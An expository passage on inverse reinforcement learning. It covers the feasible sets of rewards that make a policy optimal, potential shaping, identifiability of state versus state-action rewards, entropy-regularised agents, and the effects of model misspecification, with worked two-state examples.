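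To find every state-action reward under which a deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal, we can again choose the values first and work out the reward afterwards. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state. Then choose a loss $\ell(s,a) \ge 0$ for each rejected action, which is the amount the agent gives up by taking $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the policy. The policy's own action has a loss of zero. The reward follows:

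$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - \ell(s,a).$$

For the policy's own action, this is the Bellman equation rearranged, so the chosen numbers are the policy's values. For any other action, substituting the reward into the definition of the action value gives $Q^\pi(s,a) = V(s) - \ell(s,a)$, which is at most $V(s)$. The policy is therefore optimal, and it is the only optimal policy if every rejected action has a positive loss. Conversely, any reward under which $\pi$ is optimal has this form, with $V = V^\pi$ and $\ell = V^\pi - Q^\pi$, so each feasible reward corresponds to exactly one choice of values and losses.

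Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues derived this formula from Ng and Russell's conditions in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). They studied the whole feasible set and treated an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a rule for choosing one member of it. Their version also covers stochastic policies, with losses only for the actions the policy never takes.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n$ values and $n(k-1)$ losses to choose, or $nk$ numbers in total. A state-action reward also consists of $nk$ numbers. Observing the policy therefore fixes none of them, and the observer learns only that the losses are not negative.

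A state reward has just $n$ numbers. It must be the same for every action in a state, so the formula has to give the same result for $\pi(s)$ and for $a$, which forces

$$\ell(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s,a) \big]\, V(s').$$

The values the observer chooses determine the losses, so the observer can only choose values that make every loss zero or positive. In Ng and Russell's 5 by 5 grid, a state reward has 25 free numbers and a state-action reward has 100.

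### One policy under both domains

In the two-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, the state rewards that single out "switch in 1, stay in 2" are those with $R(2) > R(1)$. The state-action rewards that do so are

$$R(1,\text{switch}) = V(1) - 0.9\,V(2), \qquad R(1,\text{stay}) = 0.1\,V(1) - \ell_1,$$
$$R(2,\text{stay}) = 0.1\,V(2), \qquad R(2,\text{switch}) = V(2) - 0.9\,V(1) - \ell_2,$$

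for any $V(1)$ and $V(2)$ and any positive losses $\ell_1$ (for staying in state 1) and $\ell_2$ (for switching in state 2). Here are five of them:

| Reward | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $R(1,\text{stay})$ | $R(1,\text{switch})$ | $R(2,\text{stay})$ | $R(2,\text{switch})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
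| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.1 |

Reward A is the familiar state reward, and C is the indicator reward. Under D, state 1 has the higher value, but the agent leaves it because leaving gives an immediate reward of 10 and returning gives −10. No reward on states alone could explain the behaviour this way.

The state rewards that make this policy the only optimal one differ only in zero point and unit. State-action rewards have four free numbers, so two remain after the observer fixes the zero point and unit. Observing the policy still rules out a larger share of state-action rewards than of state rewards. If we draw all the rewards independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the policy is optimal for half of the state rewards but only about a third of the state-action rewards.

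If an observer has to estimate the environment, errors in that estimate also cause errors in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show that, when the policy is deterministic and the observer knows it exactly, every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs, for each state and action, by at most $\gamma$ times the error in the expected value of the next state. Suppose the observer believes that switching from state 1 fails 2 per cent of the time, when it never does. The two states differ in value by 1 under reward A and by 10 under D, so the error in the reward is at most $0.9 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 0.018$ for A and 0.18 for D.

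### Zero points and units

The zero point and unit of a state-action reward are as arbitrary as those of a state reward. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity representational. They prove that, for state rewards, only changes to the zero point or unit leave the optimal policies the same in every environment with the same states. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, since an observer can reduce it by watching the agent in more environments.

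An observer can remove the representational part of the ambiguity by convention, for instance by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Some conventions fix the unit but not the zero point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, considers only non-negative state-action rewards that sum to 1. Averaging any such reward with the constant reward that sums to 1 gives another reward that meets the same conditions and fits the same policy.

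Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so an agent with that reward may behave exactly as an agent with some other reward would. Amin and Singh point out that a method certain to recognise the first agent would therefore misjudge the second, so they don't require a method to identify constant rewards. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one also excludes constant rewards, but that is an assumption about the agent, and watching it act doesn't reveal whether another policy would have been equally good.

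### Potential shaping

Much of the remaining freedom comes from potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for every move to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this never changes which policies are optimal. They were concerned with reward design, where extra rewards along the way can help an agent learn faster, but badly chosen ones change the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. With a potential that rises towards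 the goal, the agent would lose the reward it gained by riding towards the goal when it rode away again.

The proof adds up the extra terms along a trajectory. Over the first $T$ steps they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[ \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. The whole return therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does after the start. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking and the differences between their returns stay the same.

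In the formula for the feasible set, shaping replaces $V$ with $V - \Phi$ and leaves every loss unchanged. Since $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, $V$ can be too. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ has the same value in every state.

Reward B is reward A shaped with $\Phi = V$, which reduces both values to zero. Klassen remarks that this choice would make learning easy, because the agent would only have to consider the next reward. Under A, an agent in state 1 switches because it gives up nothing now and gains later, whereas under B it switches because staying carries an immediate penalty of 0.9. Every feasible reward has a shaped version like B, in which the immediate reward is minus the loss, so an observer can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether an agent plans ahead or responds to immediate penalties.

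Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer knows certain things about the transitions.

The zero reward shows why knowing the environment helps so little. If an added term is safe for every reward in a known environment, it must be safe for the zero reward, under which all policies are optimal. They must all remain optimal after the addition, so every loss must be zero, and the formula for the feasible set reduces to $V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$. This is the average over next states of a potential shaping term with $\Phi = -V$.

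### Losses that never reverse a choice

An observer can't rule out any reward change that leaves the observed policy optimal, including changes to the losses. For example, reward E is the same as A except that it lowers the reward for switching in state 2 from 1 to −3.1. The agent doesn't switch there under either reward. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy for every reward, but this change could reverse the choice of an agent that preferred to switch in state 2, so it isn't potential shaping.

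Any two rewards that single out the same policy in the same environment are connected in this way. Shape the first with the difference between the two sets of values, then adjust the losses. In the 5 by 5 grid, 25 of the 100 free numbers belong to the shaping and 75 to the losses. (An entropy-regularised agent gives away the losses too, by taking worse actions less often, which leaves only the values free.)

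### Why state rewards leave less room for shaping

Shaping a state reward gives $R(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which contains the next state and so is generally no longer a state reward. In a fixed environment we can average over the next state and get

$$R(s) - \Phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s').$$

This depends on the action through the last term, so it is a state reward only if, in each state, all actions lead to the same expected potential.

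In the two-state environment, staying and switching lead to different states, so the two potentials must be equal, and shaping can only add a constant. In the four-state environment, the choices in states 1, 2 and 4 require the potentials of states 1, 2 and 3 to be equal. The potential of state 4 can take any value because no action leads there, so the observer can add any amount to $R(4)$.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) reports that restricting rewards to states still allows some shaping in most environments, and that the amount depends on how the states are connected. A state-action reward allows every kind of shaping if the transitions are deterministic, because the action taken in a state then determines the next state.

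State rewards can still be ambiguous in ways that matter. In the four-state environment, the rewards (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and (−0.9, −1, 1, 0) are ambiguous in this way, and they are not shaped versions of each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rejected action in state 1 loses 0.09 under the first reward and 1.71 under the second. In state 4, these losses are reversed. When the losses follow from the values, changing the values also changes the losses, unless the change is by a constant or in an unreachable state like state 4.

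The smaller feasible set is an advantage only if the agent's reward depends on the state alone. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the domain amounts to assuming this, and the assumption may not be warranted. If the agent in the two-state environment is following reward D, an observer who allows only state rewards will find a much smaller set of explanations, but all of them will be wrong.

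### Which changes preserve the optimal policies?

Skalse and colleagues classify these changes for rewards on triples, $R(s,a,s')$. Dependence on the next state adds an ambiguity they call $S'$-redistribution. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for one outcome by 10 and lowering it for the other by 10 leaves the action's average reward unchanged. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. This ambiguity does not arise with state or state-action rewards, because they do not depend on the next state.

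| Change to the reward | Effect on the values | Effect on the losses | Where it preserves the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| add $c$ everywhere | plus $c/(1-\gamma)$ | none | every environment |
| multiply by $\alpha > 0$ | times $\alpha$ | times $\alpha$ | every environment |
| potential shaping | minus $\Phi(s)$ | none | every environment with the same $\gamma$ |
| $S'$-redistribution | none | none | the given environment |
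| change positive losses to other positive losses | none | as chosen | the given environment |

Their name for all of these together, in any combination, is optimality-preserving transformations. The definition says that a new reward belongs to this class if there is a function $\Psi$ on the states such that, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \big[ R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s') \big] \le \Psi(s),$$

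with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. $\Psi$ plays the part of $V$, and the amount by which the left side falls short is the loss.

Changing the rewards can change the optimal policy even if it preserves their order. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 passes up a reward of 0.5 now for a reward of 1 one step later. If we raise the 0.5 to 0.95, the order stays the same, but the agent takes the immediate reward.

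Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to exactly this class of transformations, provided that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. A unique optimal policy meets this condition. Without the condition, an action the policy never takes might be as good as the ones it does take, so the zero reward is again a candidate. They consider the practical harm from wrongly assuming the condition mild, because the inferred reward still won't make any suboptimal action optimal.

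A second condition is that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Without this condition, when several actions are optimal, an agent could in principle encode its entire reward in the decimal digits of the probability with which it chooses one of them. An observer who knew the code could read off the reward exactly.

### States the agent never visits

Up to now the observer has known what the agent would do in every state, but a record of behaviour covers only the states the agent visits. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore argue for defining the feasible set as every reward for which the agent's policy has the highest expected return from the starting states. The policy no longer has to be optimal in states it never reaches, so the set is at least as large as before.

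Suppose the agent in the two-state environment starts in state 2 and stays there. Under a state reward, this is optimal only if $R(2) \ge R(1)$. Under a state-action reward, it can be optimal even if state 1 is much more valuable. Let staying in state 1 earn 100 per step, which gives the state a value of 1,000, and let staying in state 2 earn 1. Staying in state 2 is still optimal if the reward for switching is at most $-890$, because $-890 + 0.9 \times 1000 = 10$, which is the value of staying. Skalse and colleagues describe the general rule that rewards in unvisited states are effectively unconstrained, but the rewards for actions leading out of the visited states may have to compensate for them.

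Lazzati and colleagues also consider the case where some actions never occur in the record, so the observer cannot learn where they lead. They replace the feasible set with two sets that the observer can learn. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the policy in every environment consistent with the record, and the outer set contains the rewards that fit it in at least one of those environments. The inner set is never empty, because the indicator reward makes the expert optimal no matter where the untried actions lead.

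### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues judge the ambiguity in a feasible set by whether its rewards give different results in the observer's application, not by the size of the set. They group rewards once by the data they would produce and once by the result they would give in the application. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result.

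Computing an optimal policy for the same environment passes this test, because optimising any reward that makes a policy uniquely optimal yields that policy. But an observer who already knows the policy gains little from this, since they could just copy it. The result is more useful for other kinds of data that also determine the optimal policies, such as people's noisy comparisons of two trajectories. Records of optimal behaviour leave more ambiguity about the reward than almost any other data source Skalse and colleagues examine.

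Other uses fail the test. One is learning what the agent wants, which requires distinguishing A from D because they disagree about which state is better. Another is training a machine that may stop short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies in this case. Rewards A and E both rank "switch in 1, stay in 2" first. With equal chances of starting in either state, "always switch" has an average value of 5 under A, tied for second with "always stay". Under E, its average value is about −15.5, the lowest of the four policies. A machine that learns imperfectly from E may therefore end up with a quite different policy from one that learns imperfectly from A, although the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

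## What changes when the agent is not perfectly optimal?

A perfectly optimal agent never takes an action it considers worse, so an observer can't learn how much it would lose by doing so. An agent that makes small mistakes more often than large ones can reveal this. If the observer knows how the probability of a mistake depends on the size of the loss, they can infer the losses from how often the agent takes each action. Only the values of the states then remain unknown.

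### The entropy-regularised agent

In the most common model of such an agent, each step brings the reward $R(s,a)$ plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in that state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The entropy weight $\lambda > 0$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to act more randomly.

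Let $V(s)$ now stand for the best discounted total of rewards and bonuses from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ as before. In each state the agent chooses action probabilities $m(a)$ to make $\sum_a m(a)\,[Q(s,a) - \lambda \log m(a)]$ as large as possible. The solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

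To check this, solve the first formula for $Q$ and put the result into the quantity that the agent maximises:

$$\sum_a m(a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \lambda \log m(a)\big] = V(s) - \lambda \sum_a m(a) \log \frac{m(a)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if $m = \pi$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi$ is the only best choice.

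Every reward therefore has exactly one optimal policy, even when actions tie. Two actions with the same $Q$ have the same probability. Any constant reward makes an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy for an entropy-regularised agent, whereas no reward could do so for a perfect optimiser. However, no reward makes a deterministic policy optimal for an entropy-regularised agent.

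In the two-state environment, let the rewards be $R(1)=0$ and $R(2)=1$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. From either state the agent can go to state 1 or to state 2, so

$$V(1) = 0 + \log\!\big(e^{0.9V(1)} + e^{0.9V(2)}\big), \qquad V(2) = 1 + \log\!\big(e^{0.9V(1)} + e^{0.9V(2)}\big).$$

The logarithms are the same, so $V(2) - V(1) = 1$. $Q$ is 0.9 higher for going to state 2 than for going to state 1, so the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 0.9, and the agent moves to state 2 with probability $e^{0.9}/(1+e^{0.9}) = 0.711$ from either state. The values of states 1 and 2 are 12.41 and 13.41, higher than the perfect optimiser's 9 and 10 because they include the bonuses.

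### The losses become known, the values stay free

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues applies when an observer knows the environment, $\lambda$ and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. For any choice of values $V(s)$, this formula gives the only state-action reward under which the policy is optimal and the agent's values are $V(s)$.

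To see that any choice works, put the formula into the equation for $V$. The terms with $\gamma$ cancel, leaving

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)}{\lambda}\right) = V(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s).$$

The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the equation. The equation has only one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, like that of the ordinary Bellman optimality equation. So the chosen numbers are the agent's values, and the policy formula gives the observed $\pi$.

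This is the formula for a perfect optimiser's feasible rewards, with $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ in place of the loss $\ell(s,a)$. The observer can now calculate the losses from the action frequencies instead of having to guess them. Even the best action has a positive loss, because $V$ includes the bonus for randomness. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a state-action reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, leaving $n$ undetermined, whereas a perfectly optimal agent's policy fixes none.

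The remaining freedom is that of potential shaping, and it is still large. These three rewards all produce the policy that moves to state 2 with probability 0.711:

| $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ | $R(1,\text{stay})$ | $R(1,\text{switch})$ | $R(2,\text{stay})$ | $R(2,\text{switch})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.24 | 9.66 | −0.34 | −10.24 |

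The first is the state reward from the example. The second is $\log \pi$ itself, which gives the agent no reason to look beyond the next step. Under the third, state 1 is the better place to be, but the agent usually leaves it for an immediate reward.

Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly choose a reward of the second kind. These methods make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which assumes that the demonstrator is short-sighted. As with a perfect optimiser, data from a single environment cannot disprove this assumption, because Theorem 1 gives a short-sighted reward for every policy that assigns positive probability to every action.

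Doubling both the reward and the entropy weight $\lambda$ doubles the agent's objective and leaves its behaviour unchanged. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can therefore learn only the ratio of the reward to $\lambda$, so the scale of the reward is still a matter of convention.

### A state reward has to pass a test

If the reward depends on the state alone, the formula must give the same number for every action. Pick any action $a_0$ as a reference. Setting the formula for $a$ equal to the formula for $a_0$ removes $V(s)$ and leaves

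$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0) \big]\, V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, some state reward fits the policy if and only if these equations have a solution $V$. Like the condition for a perfect optimiser, the equations multiply differences between successor distributions by the values, but each product must now equal the number that the observed log-odds require, rather than just be positive.

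In the two-state environment, the equations for the two states are

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{go to 2 from 1})}{\Pr(\text{go to 1 from 1})} = 0.9\,\big(V(2)-V(1)\big) = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{go to 2 from 2})}{\Pr(\text{go to 1 from 2})}.$$

A state reward therefore fits only if the agent is equally likely to move to state 2 from either state. The agent with probability 0.711 meets this condition.

Now suppose the night watchman sometimes stays where he is, and switches with probability 0.731 from both states, so the log-odds of switching are 1. This requires $0.9\,(V(2)-V(1)) = 1$ from state 1 and $0.9\,(V(2)-V(1)) = -1$ from state 2. These contradict each other, so no reward on states alone fits his behavior. A state-action reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying fits it. Both states then have the same value, so he compares only the immediate rewards and switches with probability $e/(1+e)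 = 0.731$.

A perfect optimiser's policy passed the corresponding test in two cases out of four, but an entropy-regularised agent's policy passes far more rarely. In the two-state environment, a policy consists of two probabilities, and it passes only if they match. In the 5 by 5 grid, a policy has 75 free numbers, but state rewards can produce a family of policies with at most 24 dimensions, because adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change the policy.

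The test is no less strict when transitions are noisy. In Batra's example, action $b$ raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4 from state 0 and by 0.2 from state 1. Under any state reward, the log-odds of $b$ must therefore be exactly twice as large in state 0 as in state 1.

The test is especially easy to fail when different actions have the same effect on what happens next. If sounding the horn at a red light changes nothing, and the only choices are to sound it or not, an entropy-regularised driver with a state reward must sound it exactly half the time. Never sounding it therefore rules out every state reward for this driver. With a perfect optimiser, the same habit was compatible with a state reward, although the reward did not explain it.

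The test also has a version for continuous control, using the kind of system Kalman studied in 1964. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that steers a single quantity $s$, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane. If the agent steers by $a$, the next value of $s$ is $\mu_s s + \mu_a a$ plus noise of fixed size. When the reward is quadratic in $s$ and $a$, the agent's steering follows a normal distribution with mean $k_1 s + k_2$ and constant variance. Only $k_1$, $k_2$ and the variance can be estimated from the agent's behaviour, but the reward has six coefficients, so three remain free.

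Setting the coefficients that involve $a$ to zero in their formula shows that a quadratic state reward fits only if $k_1 = -\mu_s/\mu_a$. The expected next position is then $\mu_a k_2$, wherever the car is now. A driver who cares only about the car's position therefore aims for the best position at every step, so one who returns to it gradually must also care about the steering or something else that the state leaves out.

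### When the state reward is the only one that fits

Suppose two state rewards fit the same policy, and let $w(s)$ be the difference between the values they give to state $s$. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the observed log-odds:

$$\sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0) \big]\, w(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues states that, if a state reward fits at all, it is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant functions $w$ satisfy these equations. (The discount factor has to be positive, since an agent that ignores the future reveals nothing about a state reward.)

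If $w$ must be constant, the two rewards differ by a constant. If a non-constant $w$ also satisfies the equations, the rewards can differ by $w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_0)\, w(s')$. This difference varies between states, because it is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the maximum of $w$ in the state where $w$ is highest and at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the minimum in the state where $w$ is lowest.

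In the two-state environment, staying and switching lead to different states, so $w(1) = w(2)$. The observer can divide the log-odds of 0.9 by the discount factor to get $V(2) - V(1) = 1$, and the equations for the values then give $R(2) - R(1) = 1$. If the agent were a perfect optimiser, the observer could learn only that $R(2)$ was greater than $R(1)$.

In the four-state environment, a perfect optimiser behaves identically under the rewards (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and (−0.9, −1, 1, 0), although state 1's reward is positive in the first and negative in the second. An entropy-regularised agent in state 1 goes to state 3 with probability 0.52 under the first reward and 0.85 under the second, so an observer can soon tell the two rewards apart. The observer cannot learn state 4's reward from either agent, because no action leads there.

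Corollary 3 is useful only if the observer is right to assume that the reward depends only on the state. If the agent's reward depends on its actions, the test will usually reveal the mistake, but a few such rewards pass it. For example, the other two rewards in the table above produce the same policy as the state reward (0, 1), so the observer will recover (0, 1) for an agent that has either of them.

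### How much data the frequencies require

Frequencies estimated from a record are never exact, so even a reward that truly depends only on the state will narrowly fail the test. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $V$ that comes closest to satisfying the equations by least squares. For example, suppose the recorded agent went to state 2 next after 70 per cent of its visits to state 1 and 72 per cent of its visits to state 2. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.944, their average is 0.896, and the estimate of $V(2) - V(1)$ is 0.995, close to the true value of 1. For the watchman, the method averages 1 and −1 and gives both states equal values. The formula for the reward then correctly attributes the whole difference to switching and staying.

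The length of record that an observer needs depends on how random the agent is. We calculated the typical error for the state reward (0, 1), assuming that the observer knows $\lambda$ and knows that the reward depends only on the state:

| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Chance of moving to state 2 | Typical error in $R(2)-R(1)$ after 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | usually no finite estimate |
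| 1 | 0.711 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.522 | 0.70 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent goes to state 1 about once in 8,100 moves. A record of 1,000 moves has an 88 per cent chance of containing no such move, in which case the estimated log-odds are infinite. In theory, an almost perfectly optimal agent reveals its losses as fully as any other, but in practice the observer may never see the actions that reveal them. An agent that acts almost at random also reveals little, because its preferences are hard to distinguish from the noise.

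In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to continuous states with finitely many actions. They prove that the rewards compatible with a policy still have the form given by Theorem 1, with a function on the state space replacing the $n$ free numbers. They then estimate the policy from one long record and convert it into a reward. To keep the logarithms finite, they consider only policies that give every action at least a fixed minimum probability.

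A method that returns one reward still needs a rule for choosing $V$. Belomestny and colleagues take the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert is in that state and takes that action. This rule makes the answer unique but not correct. In the two-state example, it yields these numbers:

| Reward | $R(1,\text{stay})$ | $R(1,\text{switch})$ | $R(2,\text{stay})$ | $R(2,\text{switch})$ |
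|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's own | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smallest average square | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

Both rewards produce the observed behaviour, but the second depends on the action and the agent's own reward does not. Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative reward and doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their guarantees concern the distance to this representative, not to the expert's reward.

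How fast the estimate converges depends on how complicated the policy can be. If a fixed number of parameters describes the possible policies and the expert's is among them, the squared error falls almost in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the length of the record. If the observer knows only that $Q$ varies smoothly with a state of $d$ dimensions, the error falls much more slowly, roughly as $N^{-2/(d+2)}$ for functions that may have kinks but no jumps. Halving it then takes about 4 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if the observer already knows which shaping function to use. These results assume that the agent's state soon stops depending on where it started.

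In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) allow infinitely many states and actions in tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that different weights produce different behaviour. The squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With deterministic transitions and an expert who follows the model, the error is of order $d/n$, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

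This error measure counts a mistake in a weight only as much as it affects behaviour. A badly wrong weight on a feature that hardly influences the agent therefore barely weakens the guarantee. This is reasonable for imitation, but less so for predicting what the agent would do where that feature matters more.

### Unvisited states

In the two-state environment, a perfect optimiser never leaves state 2, but the entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ leaves it after about 3.5 moves on average, so the observer soon sees the agent's choices in both states.

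Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes in states the agent cannot reach. These states are the same for every reward, because an entropy-regularised agent gives every action some probability. The observer can therefore identify them from the environment and the starting states alone. For a perfect optimiser, the unvisited states depended on the policy, and the agent might have avoided a state because of its reward.

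### When the model of choice is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into action probabilities, but we don't know this about people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied how far a demonstrator can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Their more lenient standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

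A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often. The log-odds between two actions are proportional to their difference in $Q$, where $Q$ is that of a perfect optimiser and contains no bonus for randomness. An observer who assumes this model infers a reward under which the most frequent action has the highest $Q$. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the optimal ones, no matter how the other frequencies arise.

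Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 95 per cent of the time, however large the difference in value. A Boltzmann observer will correctly infer which action is better but will get the size of the difference wrong, because the agent behaves identically when $R(2)$ is 1 and when it is 100. Skalse and Abate show that, under the stricter standard, the only tolerable error is in the temperature, the number that converts differences in $Q$ into log-odds. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, as a wrong $\lambda$ does for the entropy-regularised agent.

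An entropy-regularised agent's most frequent action may not be the optimal one. In the two-state environment, let both actions in state 1 earn 0, and let staying in state 2 earn 0.1 and switching there earn −10. A perfect optimiser goes to state 2 and stays there, earning 0.1 at every step. The entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ stays in state 1 with probability 0.78, because it can act at random there without losing reward, whereas any randomness in state 2 risks losing 10. Both the entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational models describe an agent that prefers better actions, but an observer who mistakes this agent for a Boltzmann-rational one will wrongly conclude that staying in state 1 is optimal.

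### Errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except in trivial environments. A small error is enough, because the observer has so much freedom in choosing $V$. Suppose that the agent with probability 0.711 has a discount factor of 0.9, the observer believes it is 0.8, and the inference method happens to choose $V(1) = 100$ and $V(2) = 0$. The reward it returns is

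$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - 0.8\,V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state to which the action leads. It fits the observed behaviour perfectly at a discount factor of 0.8. At the true factor of 0.9, the shaping no longer cancels, and what remains is an extra reward of $0.1\,V(s')$, or 10, for every arrival in state 1. A perfect optimiser with this reward goes to state 1 and stays there, the opposite of what the demonstrator's reward calls for.

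Assuming a state reward limits the damage, but it doesn't help the observer notice the error. The discount factor enters the equations of Theorem 5 only as a multiplier of $V$, so a policy that passes the test with one positive discount factor passes with every other. If the true factor is $\gamma$ and the observer uses $\hat\gamma$, we get

$$\hat R(s) = R(s) + \left( \frac{\gamma}{\hat\gamma} - 1 \right) V(s)$$

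when the reward is identifiable, apart from a constant. An observer who underestimates the agent's patience thus adds part of a state's long-term value to its reward. In the two-state environment, using 0.8 instead of 0.9 merely raises $R(2) - R(1)$ from 1 to 1.125. In a larger environment, the same error could make a corridor look rewarding because it leads to something the agent likes.

### Small errors in the observed policy

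In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that a model of the agent's choices can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward even if its predictions are only very slightly wrong. They compared rewards by how they rank policies, so a difference in scale alone did not count as an error.

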